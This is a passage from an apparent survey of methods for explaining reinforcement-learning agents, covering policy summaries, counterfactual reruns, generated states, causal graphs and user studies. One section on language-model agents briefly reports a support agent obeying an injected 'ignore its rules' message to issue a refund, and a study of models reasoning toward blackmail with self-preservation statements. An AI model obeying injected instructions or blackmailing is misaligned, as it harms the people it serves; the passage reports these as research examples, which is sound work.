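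In the first experiment, 74 people compared three Frogger agents that averaged 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. The researchers expected HIGHLIGHTS users to struggle because all three agents played decently. Participants saw either HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS summaries, each made of five ten-state clips, and chose the better player from each pair. The DISAGREEMENTS group was correct significantly more often for every pair (p < 0.001 for both pairs that included the strongest agent, and p = 0.018 for the other). Amitai and Amir call the improvement vast. The two weaker agents' averages came from only ten games each, so it is less certain which of them was better.

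People who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips sometimes rejected the strongest agent because it seemed indecisive. *I Don't Think So* traces this impression to one clip in which the frog hopped back and forth between logs. The clip didn't show another agent in the same position, so viewers had nothing to compare the hopping with.

The second experiment produced weaker evidence. Each of 45 people saw both kinds of summary and judged which of two motorway agents showed a trait more strongly, such as keeping its distance from other cars. People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS in one of two comparisons (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips happened to show the distance-keeping car only in the right-hand lane, which the other agent preferred. In the other comparison, they did worse with DISAGREEMENTS on one question, though not significantly (p = 0.187). Neither experiment found a significant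 difference in confidence or satisfaction.

DISAGREEMENTS compares two agents' policies rather than the options open to one agent. Suppose the leader overtakes a lorry and the disagreer stays behind it. The disagreer's path shows what happens when the disagreer stays behind and then continues to follow its own policy. If the leader had stayed behind, it might have pulled out a second later. The comparison helps someone choose between the two agents, but it does not show what the leader gained by overtaking.

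### Robots with continuous actions

DISAGREEMENTS also needs agents that choose from a list of separate actions. Two robots that set their speed and direction as exact numbers will almost never choose identical values, so nearly every state would count as a disagreement. In *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023) instead search for situations in which the robots' behaviour diverges.

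One program compares two robots by running each in its own copy of a scene, where it has to cross a crowd of ten simulated people. The same events happen in both copies. A search algorithm tries out sequences of events and gives higher scores to those that make the robots act differently and end up far apart. Scoring only the difference in actions would not be enough, because the robots could keep swerving in opposite directions without ever moving far from each other.

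Du and colleagues tested this with 40 people and three robots taken from different stages of training.

| Task | Scenes found by the search | Random scenes | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two robots | 95% | 54% | 50% |
| Rank all three robots correctly | 65% | 30% | 17% |

The differences are large, and the method does not need either robot's action values. But Du and colleagues compared it only with random scenes, not with HIGHLIGHTS or DISAGREEMENTS. The search can also make the crowd move in unusual ways, because its score does not require events to be likely. A viewer learns which robot copes better in the situations where the two differ most, but not how often those situations arise.

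### Forcing one agent to act differently

Explaining a single agent's decision requires both paths to come from that agent. *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023) adapted DISAGREEMENTS for this purpose as Contrastive Highlights. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2024) presented a fuller version, COViz (Counterfactual Outcome Visualization).

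The program runs 200 simulated drives. In every state, it uses the agent's action values to find the best and second-best actions. It forces the second-best action, returns control to the agent's policy and records the seven states that follow. It then resets the simulator and lets the agent continue with the best action. The researchers chose seven steps because a shorter path might not show a difference, while a longer one would depend more and more on later events.

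Each state now has two possible futures. COViz ranks the states by

|V(x) − V(y)|,

where x and y are the states that the agent reaches after seven steps on its chosen path and on the alternative, and V is its own estimate of their value. A summary contains the four highest-ranked pairs, with a limit on how much they may overlap. In the video, a red rectangle starts around the agent's car and moves away as the alternative path separates from the real one.

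COViz in effect simulates the first few steps of what the action value predicts for the second-best action. Recordings of an agent that always takes its preferred action never contain this path, so the program has to force the agent to take the second-best action.

### What people learned from COViz

Amitai and colleagues tested whether COViz helped people identify the preferences of three agents driving on a motorway. The agents earned different rewards for high speed, changing lanes and driving in the right-hand lane. After watching four scenes of an agent driving, people said which of two rewards it prioritised.

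Guessing in the COViz study would probably have been right a third of the time. The study seems to have let people answer that the agent was indifferent between the two rewards, as did the Contrastive Highlights studies and *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. The COViz paper describes scores of 0.42 and 0.45 as better than random, whereas guessing between only two answers would score 0.5 on average.

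| What people saw | Share correct, first study (115 people) | Share correct, second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 0.31 | Not tested |
| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz with reward bars | 0.64 | 0.63 |

People who saw the plain summary did no better than guessing. In the first study, where each person saw only one kind of explanation, the combination of COViz and reward bars did significantly better than either alone (p < 0.001) and better than the plain summary (p = 0.002). COViz and reward bars did not differ significantly (p = 0.22). Amitai and colleagues conclude that COViz also helps by itself. Their support is the difference between COViz alone (0.42) and the plain summary (0.31), but they report no test of that difference, and each group had about 30 people.

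In the second study, each person saw all three explanations, each with a different agent. The combination again did significantly better than COViz or reward bars alone (p < 0.001). People always saw the combination last, so practice could have raised its scores. But scores in the first study, which did not have this problem, were almost the same, so the advantage of the combination is fairly well established.

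The cause of the advantage is less clear. The paper describes the bars shown alone as covering the agent's chosen action, and those shown with COViz as also covering the alternative. A viewer often needs both sets to see why the agent made its choice, as in the earlier example of the car that overtook for speed although its tallest bar was for keeping right. People who saw the combination may have benefited from the extra bars as well as the video.

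The choice of states also mattered. Amitai and colleagues repeated the experiment with states sampled according to how often the agent encountered them. All three explanations helped about equally when those states were informative, but when they were not, only people shown the combination did better than guessing.

Satisfaction did not rise with accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 7, people in the first study gave the plain summary 5.4, the combination 5.29, reward bars 5.06 and COViz 4.9. None of these differences was significant, but the plain summary group gave the highest average rating despite answering least accurately. In the second study, people answered most accurately with the combination, but 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked COViz first. One participant found the combination "too confusing".

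### Limits of forcing one action

An agent can often undo a forced action at the next step. Amitai and colleagues first tried choosing states by the differences between action values, much as HIGHLIGHTS does. The original and alternative paths were almost identical because the agent had a strong incentive to return to its original course. If the motorway car has to stay behind a lorry for one step, it may pull out at the next, and seven steps later the cars in the two paths are nearly level. The clip shows only that a brief delay made little difference, but a viewer might conclude that overtaking itself had little effect.

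Ranking states by where the paths end avoids such pairs, but it favours moments when a single action is hard to reverse. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead. For example, the program could make the car stay behind for ten seconds to show the effect of not overtaking. Someone would have to choose the sequence's length, and a longer sequence would show behaviour further from what the agent would do by itself.

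Even when only one action is forced, someone has to choose which one. Amitai and colleagues chose the agent's second-best action because they considered it the most likely alternative and often the most informative. But a viewer may have a different alternative in mind. If the car's second-best action was to accelerate before changing lane, the clip will not help someone who wants to know why it didn't brake. The algorithm could instead use the worst action or one the viewer picks, but the experiments tested neither.

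COViz also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier moment, which is possible in some video games and driving simulators but not on a real road. The alternative path is only as accurate as the simulation. If simulated drivers make room for a merging car more readily than real drivers do, the merge will look safer than it would be on a real road. Even an accurate pair of paths shows only what each action leads to and doesn't show whether the lorry or the exit sign made the agent choose one of them.

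### New chance events or the same ones

Suppose the motorway car overtakes a lorry and arrives late. A program reruns the trip from just before the car overtook, makes it stay behind the lorry, and this time the car arrives on time. If the traffic in the rerun comes from new random numbers, the improvement may be luck. If 20% of trips end late whichever action the car takes, a rerun of a late trip will still end on time 80% of the time.

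A rerun with new chance events is an intervention. Repeating it many times and averaging the results would show how the action changes the chance of arriving late from that moment. One pair of clips contains only a single rerun, so it provides little evidence of that effect.

To show what would have happened on that particular trip, the program must keep the chance events the same, so that the driver ahead still brakes for the same reason. The result is then a counterfactual, and one rerun is enough if the program controls every source of chance. Restarting the random number generator from the same point may not keep the events the same, because many simulators take random numbers from a single sequence. If staying behind uses one number fewer, every later event gets a different number. To prevent this, the designer has to tie each number to a particular event.

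The pseudocode for COViz reloads a saved state but does not specify whether the simulator then reuses the same random numbers. Despite the method's name, its alternative path is a counterfactual only if the simulator does so. Otherwise, it is one sample from an intervention. Du and colleagues give both robots the same events, but they do so to compare two policies.

### Rerunning language-model agents

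Developers of language-model agents have a similar problem when a long run fails and they cannot tell from the log which step caused the failure. Asking another language model to read the log and pick the step has worked poorly. The best accuracy that *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites from a 2025 benchmark is about 14%.

Shah's example is a customer-support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. To find the responsible step, Shah's program keeps everything before a given step, has the same model choose that step again, and lets the run continue from there. It repeats this many times because the model may choose differently each time, and compares how often the runs end badly.

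Rerunning from a step also makes the agent redo every later step. Suppose the agent decides to refund half the time when it receives this message, and always carries out its decision. Rerunning from the decision then cuts bad outcomes from 100% to 50%. Rerunning from the harmless order lookup has the same effect, because the agent makes the decision again. Rerunning from the refund changes nothing. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step whose rerun still makes a clear difference, which here is the decision.

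That rule does not work well when two mistakes cause a failure together. In one of Shah's tests, a run failed only if two steps both went wrong, and each had a 30% chance of doing so. With both steps left to chance, 9% of runs failed. Forcing one step to go wrong raised the rate to 30%, and forcing the other as well raised it to 100%. Shah's program averages each step's contribution over both possible orders, a method known as the Shapley value, which assigns each step (21 + 70) ÷ 2 = 45.5 percentage points. The program's estimates for the two steps were 44 and 45. These tests used small artificial systems with known causes, so they show that the calculations work, but not that the program finds the right step in a complicated real run.

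Unlike the motorway car, a language-model agent may not return to its original course after one action is changed. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web agent's chosen action from its options at the first step and ran the agent again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original run and the rerun in only 28% of pairs, and it was often on quite different pages in the two runs. This divergence makes the effect of the change easy to see, but comparing the runs step by step soon stops being meaningful.

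In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied language models that wrote out their reasoning before deciding whether to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. When the researchers removed a sentence and had the model continue, the same idea often reappeared later, so they repeated the removal until the idea no longer returned and then measured its effect on the decision. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts and had almost no effect, while sentences that formed a plan had a larger one. Someone who read only the original reasoning could easily have mistaken self-preservation for the motive.

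The choice of replacement also affected the results. Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, and these usually had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model produced at that point had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A handwritten edit may therefore have little effect because it does not fit the model's reasoning, rather than because the idea is unimportant.

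Some methods look for a replacement action that would have made a failed run succeed. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three corrections for each step and counts the step as responsible if any of them leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. A successful correction shows that changing the step could have made the run succeed, but it doesn't show that the step caused the failure. If an agent copies a wrong figure at step two and uses it at step five, correcting the calculation at step five may produce the right answer even though the mistake was made at step two.

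Bonagiri and colleagues could also rerun the consequences of a correction only for the coding tasks, where they had a program to execute. Those tasks account for 201 of the repairs. For the other 354, on mathematics, web search and medical browsing, a model predicted the outcome. These predictions are weaker evidence about causes, because they may be wrong in the same way as a guess from the log.

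Software tasks are well suited to real reruns because a program can copy the files and tests at any point. In a case from *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), an agent fixed a bug but failed a hidden test because of a typo in an error message. The program returned to the edit with the typo and had the agent try again. This time the message was correct and the run passed. Actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or a payment, are harder to repeat. Shah's demonstrations replace the tools for such actions with imitations that give reproducible results.

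Even if the environment can be reset exactly, an agent may act differently by chance. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a search agent's results, reruns the agent from there and attributes any later difference to the missing document. This is valid only if the agent would have repeated its original run had the document stayed. According to Shah, models that run on a provider's servers can give different answers to identical input even at settings meant to remove randomness, though a model on a local machine with a fixed random seed can repeat its run exactly. If the agent can't repeat its run exactly, the reruns need to be compared with a group of reruns that keep the document.

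*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) aims for a true counterfactual by keeping the chance events from the original run. A language model can choose each word by adding a random number to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The program saves these numbers and reuses them when it reruns the agent with a different user instruction. The chance events in the environment are hidden, so a neural network estimates which ones would explain what the agent observed. A simulator then uses this estimate to predict how the environment would have responded. The result is specific to the original run, but it can be wrong if the estimate or the simulator is inaccurate.

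## Changing the situation and modelling causes

Some researchers look for the feature that led to an agent's choice, such as a lorry or an exit sign, by generating altered images of the scene or searching for similar situations. Others change the agent's earlier actions or build an explicit model of what causes what.

| Method | Open question it addresses | What it needs | How it can accompany a summary |
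|---|---|---|---|
| Generated states | Which feature the agent responded to | Many recorded states and actions, and for one version the agent's network | An altered picture beside each selected state |
| Search for reachable states | Which feature the agent responded to | The agent and a simulator that can restore a saved state | The same |
| Altered action sequences | What other actions would have led to | A simulator, and a definition of failure or reward | A second clip beside a clip of a failure |
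| Causal graph | What each action is good for | A correct graph and the agent's training experience | A written answer beside a clip |
| Model with fixed chance events | What would have happened in this very case | Records, a model of the environment and an assumption about chance | A second trajectory beside the recorded one |

None of these methods works out an agent's goal from its behaviour.

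### Pictures in which the agent would act differently

A *counterfactual state* is the real situation changed just enough that the agent would choose a different action. Suppose Pac-Man goes left even though the quickest route to a pill is to the right. If removing the nearby ghost would make it go right, the ghost explains the detour.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produce such pictures for Atari games in four steps:

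1. An encoder compresses the game image into 16 numbers. The researchers train a second network to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, and train the encoder to make that prediction fail. The numbers then describe the scene without the details that inform the agent's choice.
2. A generator learns to redraw the image from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
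3. To explain a decision, the program takes the agent's internal representation of the image and shifts it as little as possible until the agent would favour another action. A further network keeps the shifted representation similar to ones that the agent really produces.
4. The generator combines the new action probabilities with the original 16 numbers to draw the altered scene.

Olson and colleagues asked 60 people which of two Space Invaders agents was flawed. The flawed agent could not see its own ship but scored about as well as the other. People watched a full game by each agent, then studied ten of each agent's decisions, each shown with a second picture beside it. For half of the people, the second picture was a generated, altered version of the first. For the rest, the program searched 25 million recorded frames for the most similar one in which the agent had acted differently.

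| Altered pictures | Found the flawed agent from video alone | Found it after seeing the pictures | Named the flaw after seeing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Nearest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had identified the flaw from the videos. The generated pictures clearly helped, but the real frames often differed from the original in so many ways that they confused people. However, the flaw suited the method unusually well, because the ship never moved in the pictures generated for the agent that could not see it. The researchers had also tuned that agent's generator to make the changes in its pictures easier to see.

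### Checking whether the agent would really act differently

The generator in this method learns to redraw scenes, but its training doesn't test whether a new scene changes the agent's action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the problem as image translation. It sorts recorded states by the action the agent chose, then trains a network to move a picture from one group to another, much as other networks turn a horse into a zebra without changing the background. The training favours pictures that look real, that a second network assigns to the intended action, and that return to the original when translated back. *GANterfactual-RL* needs only states and actions, not access to the agent's network.

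When the researchers fed the pictures back to five agents, each agent took the intended action for 46% to 70% of them, compared with only 17% to 28% of the pictures made with the earlier method. Most of the earlier method's pictures therefore did not show what they were supposed to. Huber and colleagues think these pictures still exposed the flawed agent because they revealed which object it ignored.

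Their user study added altered pictures to a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summary. People saw five states from each of three Pac-Man agents and picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. A slider turned each original state into its altered version.

| What people saw | Participants after exclusions | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected states only | 30 | 0.80 |
| With pictures from the earlier method | 28 | 1.18 |
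| With pictures from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The new pictures did significantly better than the states alone (p = 0.001) and than the earlier pictures (p = 0.038). This is direct evidence that changing the situation can add something to a summary. The size of the benefit is less certain, because seven of the 30 people recruited for the best-performing group were excluded, while none were excluded from the group without pictures. People could be excluded for never looking at the altered pictures, so those who remained may have been more attentive.

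The pictures did not help people choose which agent would score more or survive longer. People were also more satisfied with the plain states than with the states that had the earlier pictures (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5), and the new pictures did not raise satisfaction.

### Impossible scenes and several changes at once

A generated scene may be impossible in the actual game. In the game Seaquest the player has one submarine, but one of Olson and colleagues' generated pictures contains two. Small objects such as shots sometimes vanish. Thirty people rated the realism of the generated Space Invaders pictures at 4.00 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.97 for real frames. An agent's response to an impossible scene is a fact about its network, but may be a poor guide to how the agent acts in scenes it will meet.

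Even a realistic picture can mislead if it changes several things at once. In the earlier log, every pedestrian is on a crossing and the car always brakes for them. A generator trained on that log would probably make the car drive on by removing both the pedestrian and the crossing, because every recorded state in which the car drives on lacks both. But all four candidate policies drive on in that scene, so the picture would not help distinguish between them. The useful test is a pedestrian without a crossing, but the log contains no such scene, and training would discourage the generator from producing one because it would look unrealistic.

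In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) measured both problems in a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations. The agent observes 38 features, such as the number of bikes at each station, and decides how many bikes to move and where. The researchers picked 100 states by the range of their action values, as HIGHLIGHTS does. They compared a version of GANterfactual-RL adapted to numerical data with three versions of RACCER, which searches for states the agent could reach.

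| Method | Plausible results | Features changed | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | 82% | 69% | Under a millisecond, after about 16 hours of training |
| RACCER, tree search | 100% | 31% | 191 seconds |
| RACCER, changing future actions | 100% | 57% | 35 seconds |
| RACCER, changing past actions | 100% | 59% | 71 seconds |

A state counted as "plausible" if it passed three checks, one of which was that no station held more bikes than it had room for. The searches pass automatically because they only visit states that the simulator can produce. But even the method that changed the fewest features changed about 12 of the 38, and a person who sees 12 differences cannot tell which one mattered. A designer could narrow down the cause by undoing the changes one at a time and noting when the agent returns to its original action.

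The study also counted any change of action as a success, so a state in which the agent moved nine bikes instead of ten would qualify. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether the explanations helped anyone.

### Changing what the agent did earlier

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) argues for changing an agent's past actions instead of its present state. In its example, a car crashes, and an altered picture shows that it would have been safe in the left lane. This is little help if another vehicle was blocking the way there.

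Their program takes the last few actions before a failure and searches for a different sequence, from the same starting point, that avoids it. It replays each candidate with the chance events of the original run, such as the movements of other cars, and rejects any that still fail. It also reruns candidates with new chance events to estimate how reliably they work. The search repeatedly combines and alters sequences, favouring those that are reliable and whose changes are few, small and recent. These aims conflict, so the program returns several options, perhaps one that slows down and another that changes lane.

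In a motorway simulator, ACTER found a way to avoid 89% of 247 crashes by changing some of the last five actions. On average, these changed sequences avoided a crash in 85% of reruns with new traffic. Gajcin and Dusparic also tried changing a single action at a moment chosen by other rules. Changing it where HIGHLIGHTS scored the state highest avoided 23% of crashes, whereas changing it where the agent was least certain avoided 53%. In a farming simulator, changing the action at the HIGHLIGHTS moment avoided 92% of plant deaths, while changing it at the least certain moment avoided none. Changing the action when the most is at stake therefore does not always prevent the failure.

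The farming results also show why the two kinds of rerun matter. ACTER found a way to save every plant under the original weather, but the paper's table gives these sequences a reliability of zero under new weather. (The text nevertheless describes ACTER as the most robust method in both tasks.)

A study with 60 people found no practical benefit from showing altered actions. One group saw ten crashes with the altered actions that would have prevented them, while the other learned only which action needed changing. In nine new crashes, both groups identified the action to change about 42% of the time. The first group found a correct remedy in 17% of cases and the second in 18.5%. Yet the first group reported significantly more confidence in its understanding (p = 0.034). The study had no group without explanations, so both kinds may have helped.

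Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to actions that are exact amounts, such as insulin doses. They train a new policy to maximise

G(τ′) − λD(τ, τ′),

where G(τ′) is the total reward of the new trajectory, D measures how far its actions depart from the recorded ones, and λ sets the importance of staying close. In one simulated hour of treatment, the recorded doses earned a reward of 12.8 and a slightly different series earned 13.7. A user can also require the policy to follow a rule in certain states, such as giving 0.03 units of insulin whenever blood glucose falls below 100 mg/dL.

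Unlike ACTER, this method draws new chance events for each attempt and counts a stretch as a success if any attempt earns more reward than the recording. In a spacecraft-landing game, it succeeded for 81% of recorded stretches, but rerunning the policy that produced the recordings succeeded for 61%. A higher reward is therefore weak evidence that the altered actions caused the improvement. The test set had only 12 stretches, and Dong and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

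### Reading an answer from a causal graph

A person can also write down how the task works and have a program derive explanations from that. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, did this for an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. They drew a graph with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first affects the second, and labelled each arrow with the action that causes the effect. For example, supply depots and barracks both affect the size of the army, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the player destroys.

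The graph gives only the directions. The program estimates the size of each effect from the agent's training experience, using ordinary regression. Suppose a viewer asks why the agent built a supply depot and not a barracks:

1. The program follows the arrows from each action to the rewards. One chain runs from depots to army to destruction, and the other from barracks to army to destruction.
2. It estimates the conditions under which building a barracks would have been the right choice. In the published example, the player would need three depots but has one.
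3. It keeps only what differs, and answers that the agent wanted more depots in order to destroy more units and buildings.

The graph describes the game, not the agent's network. The answer explains what a depot is good for, but this is the agent's real reason for building one only if the agent acts on the relationships in the graph. The method would give the same explanation for an agent that had learned to build depots out of habit. As a partial check, Madumal and colleagues used the equations to predict the agent's next action. The predictions were right about 95% of the time in StarCraft II but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method doesn't handle well.

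In a study with 120 participants, the explanations helped people predict the agent's actions. Each participant watched five 15-second clips, and in all but one group they could also ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, earning two points for a correct answer and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation with the clips | Average score out of 16 |
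|---|---|
| Causal graph | 10.90 |
| More detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

People did significantly better with the simpler graph than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with the list of variables (p = 0.034). The graph did not significantly raise their trust. A person who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so clips alone helped very little here.

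People who had only watched clips also seldom answered "I don't know". When the researchers gave that answer no points, the group's average fell from 8.53 to 8.47, so its 30 members must have chosen it about twice in 240 answers. Offering viewers that option is evidently not enough to make them notice which questions the clips leave unanswered.

The method's main drawback is that someone has to draw the causal graph by hand. With nine variables, that person has to consider 36 pairs, and the bike-sharing scheme's 38 features would make 703. If they leave out an arrow, every explanation that depends on it will be wrong or missing. Saulières also names the handmade model as the method's shortcoming and lists later systems that learn a sparse graph during training. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023), a program changes the agent's action inside a model of the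 environment, simulates the next few steps and contrasts the two causal chains. This avoids rewinding a simulator, but any error in the model carries over into the explanation.

### Why fixed chance events do not give a unique answer

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows with an example that even exact probabilities leave some counterfactual questions unanswered. In the example, an action has four possible outcomes, and the alternative action changes their probabilities.

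| Outcome | Chance with the action taken | Chance with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

Outcome 2 occurred. To keep the chance events of this case fixed, a structural model first has to infer them from that outcome.

Suppose chance works by drawing a number between 0 and 1, with each outcome occupying a stretch of that range equal in length to its probability. If the outcomes lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative, outcome 3 occupies that stretch, so it would have happened. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, outcome 4 would have happened instead. Both models match every percentage in the table, so no amount of data, even from experiments, could show which is right.

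Oberst and Sontag consider the first answer unreasonable, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 unchanged. They propose that an observed outcome should give way only to one whose probability has grown by a larger factor. One model that obeys this rule picks the outcome j with the highest value of

ln pⱼ + gⱼ,

where pⱼ is the outcome's probability and gⱼ is a random number drawn separately for each outcome. To answer the counterfactual question, the program keeps the random numbers consistent with what happened and changes only the probabilities. In the example, outcome 2 would then have happened anyway about 77% of the time, and outcome 4 otherwise. This is a third answer from the same table, and it rests on an assumption that nobody can test.

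The same difficulty affects simulators. When ACTER replays a crash with the original chance events, the result depends on how the programmer used random numbers to generate traffic. Another simulator with identical probabilities might produce a different result. The problem disappears only if the environment involves no chance.

Oberst and Sontag use their model to find trajectories that deserve an expert's attention. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and trained a treatment policy on records that omitted blood glucose and diabetes. The new policy scored better on standard evaluations than the one that had produced the records, although it was worse. The researchers then paired each patient's record with the model's prediction under the new policy, and picked out the patients who had died but were predicted to live, about 10% of the total.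 In one case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The predicted recovery was unreliable because the model had no glucose data, but a doctor who checked the full chart could have spotted the fault.
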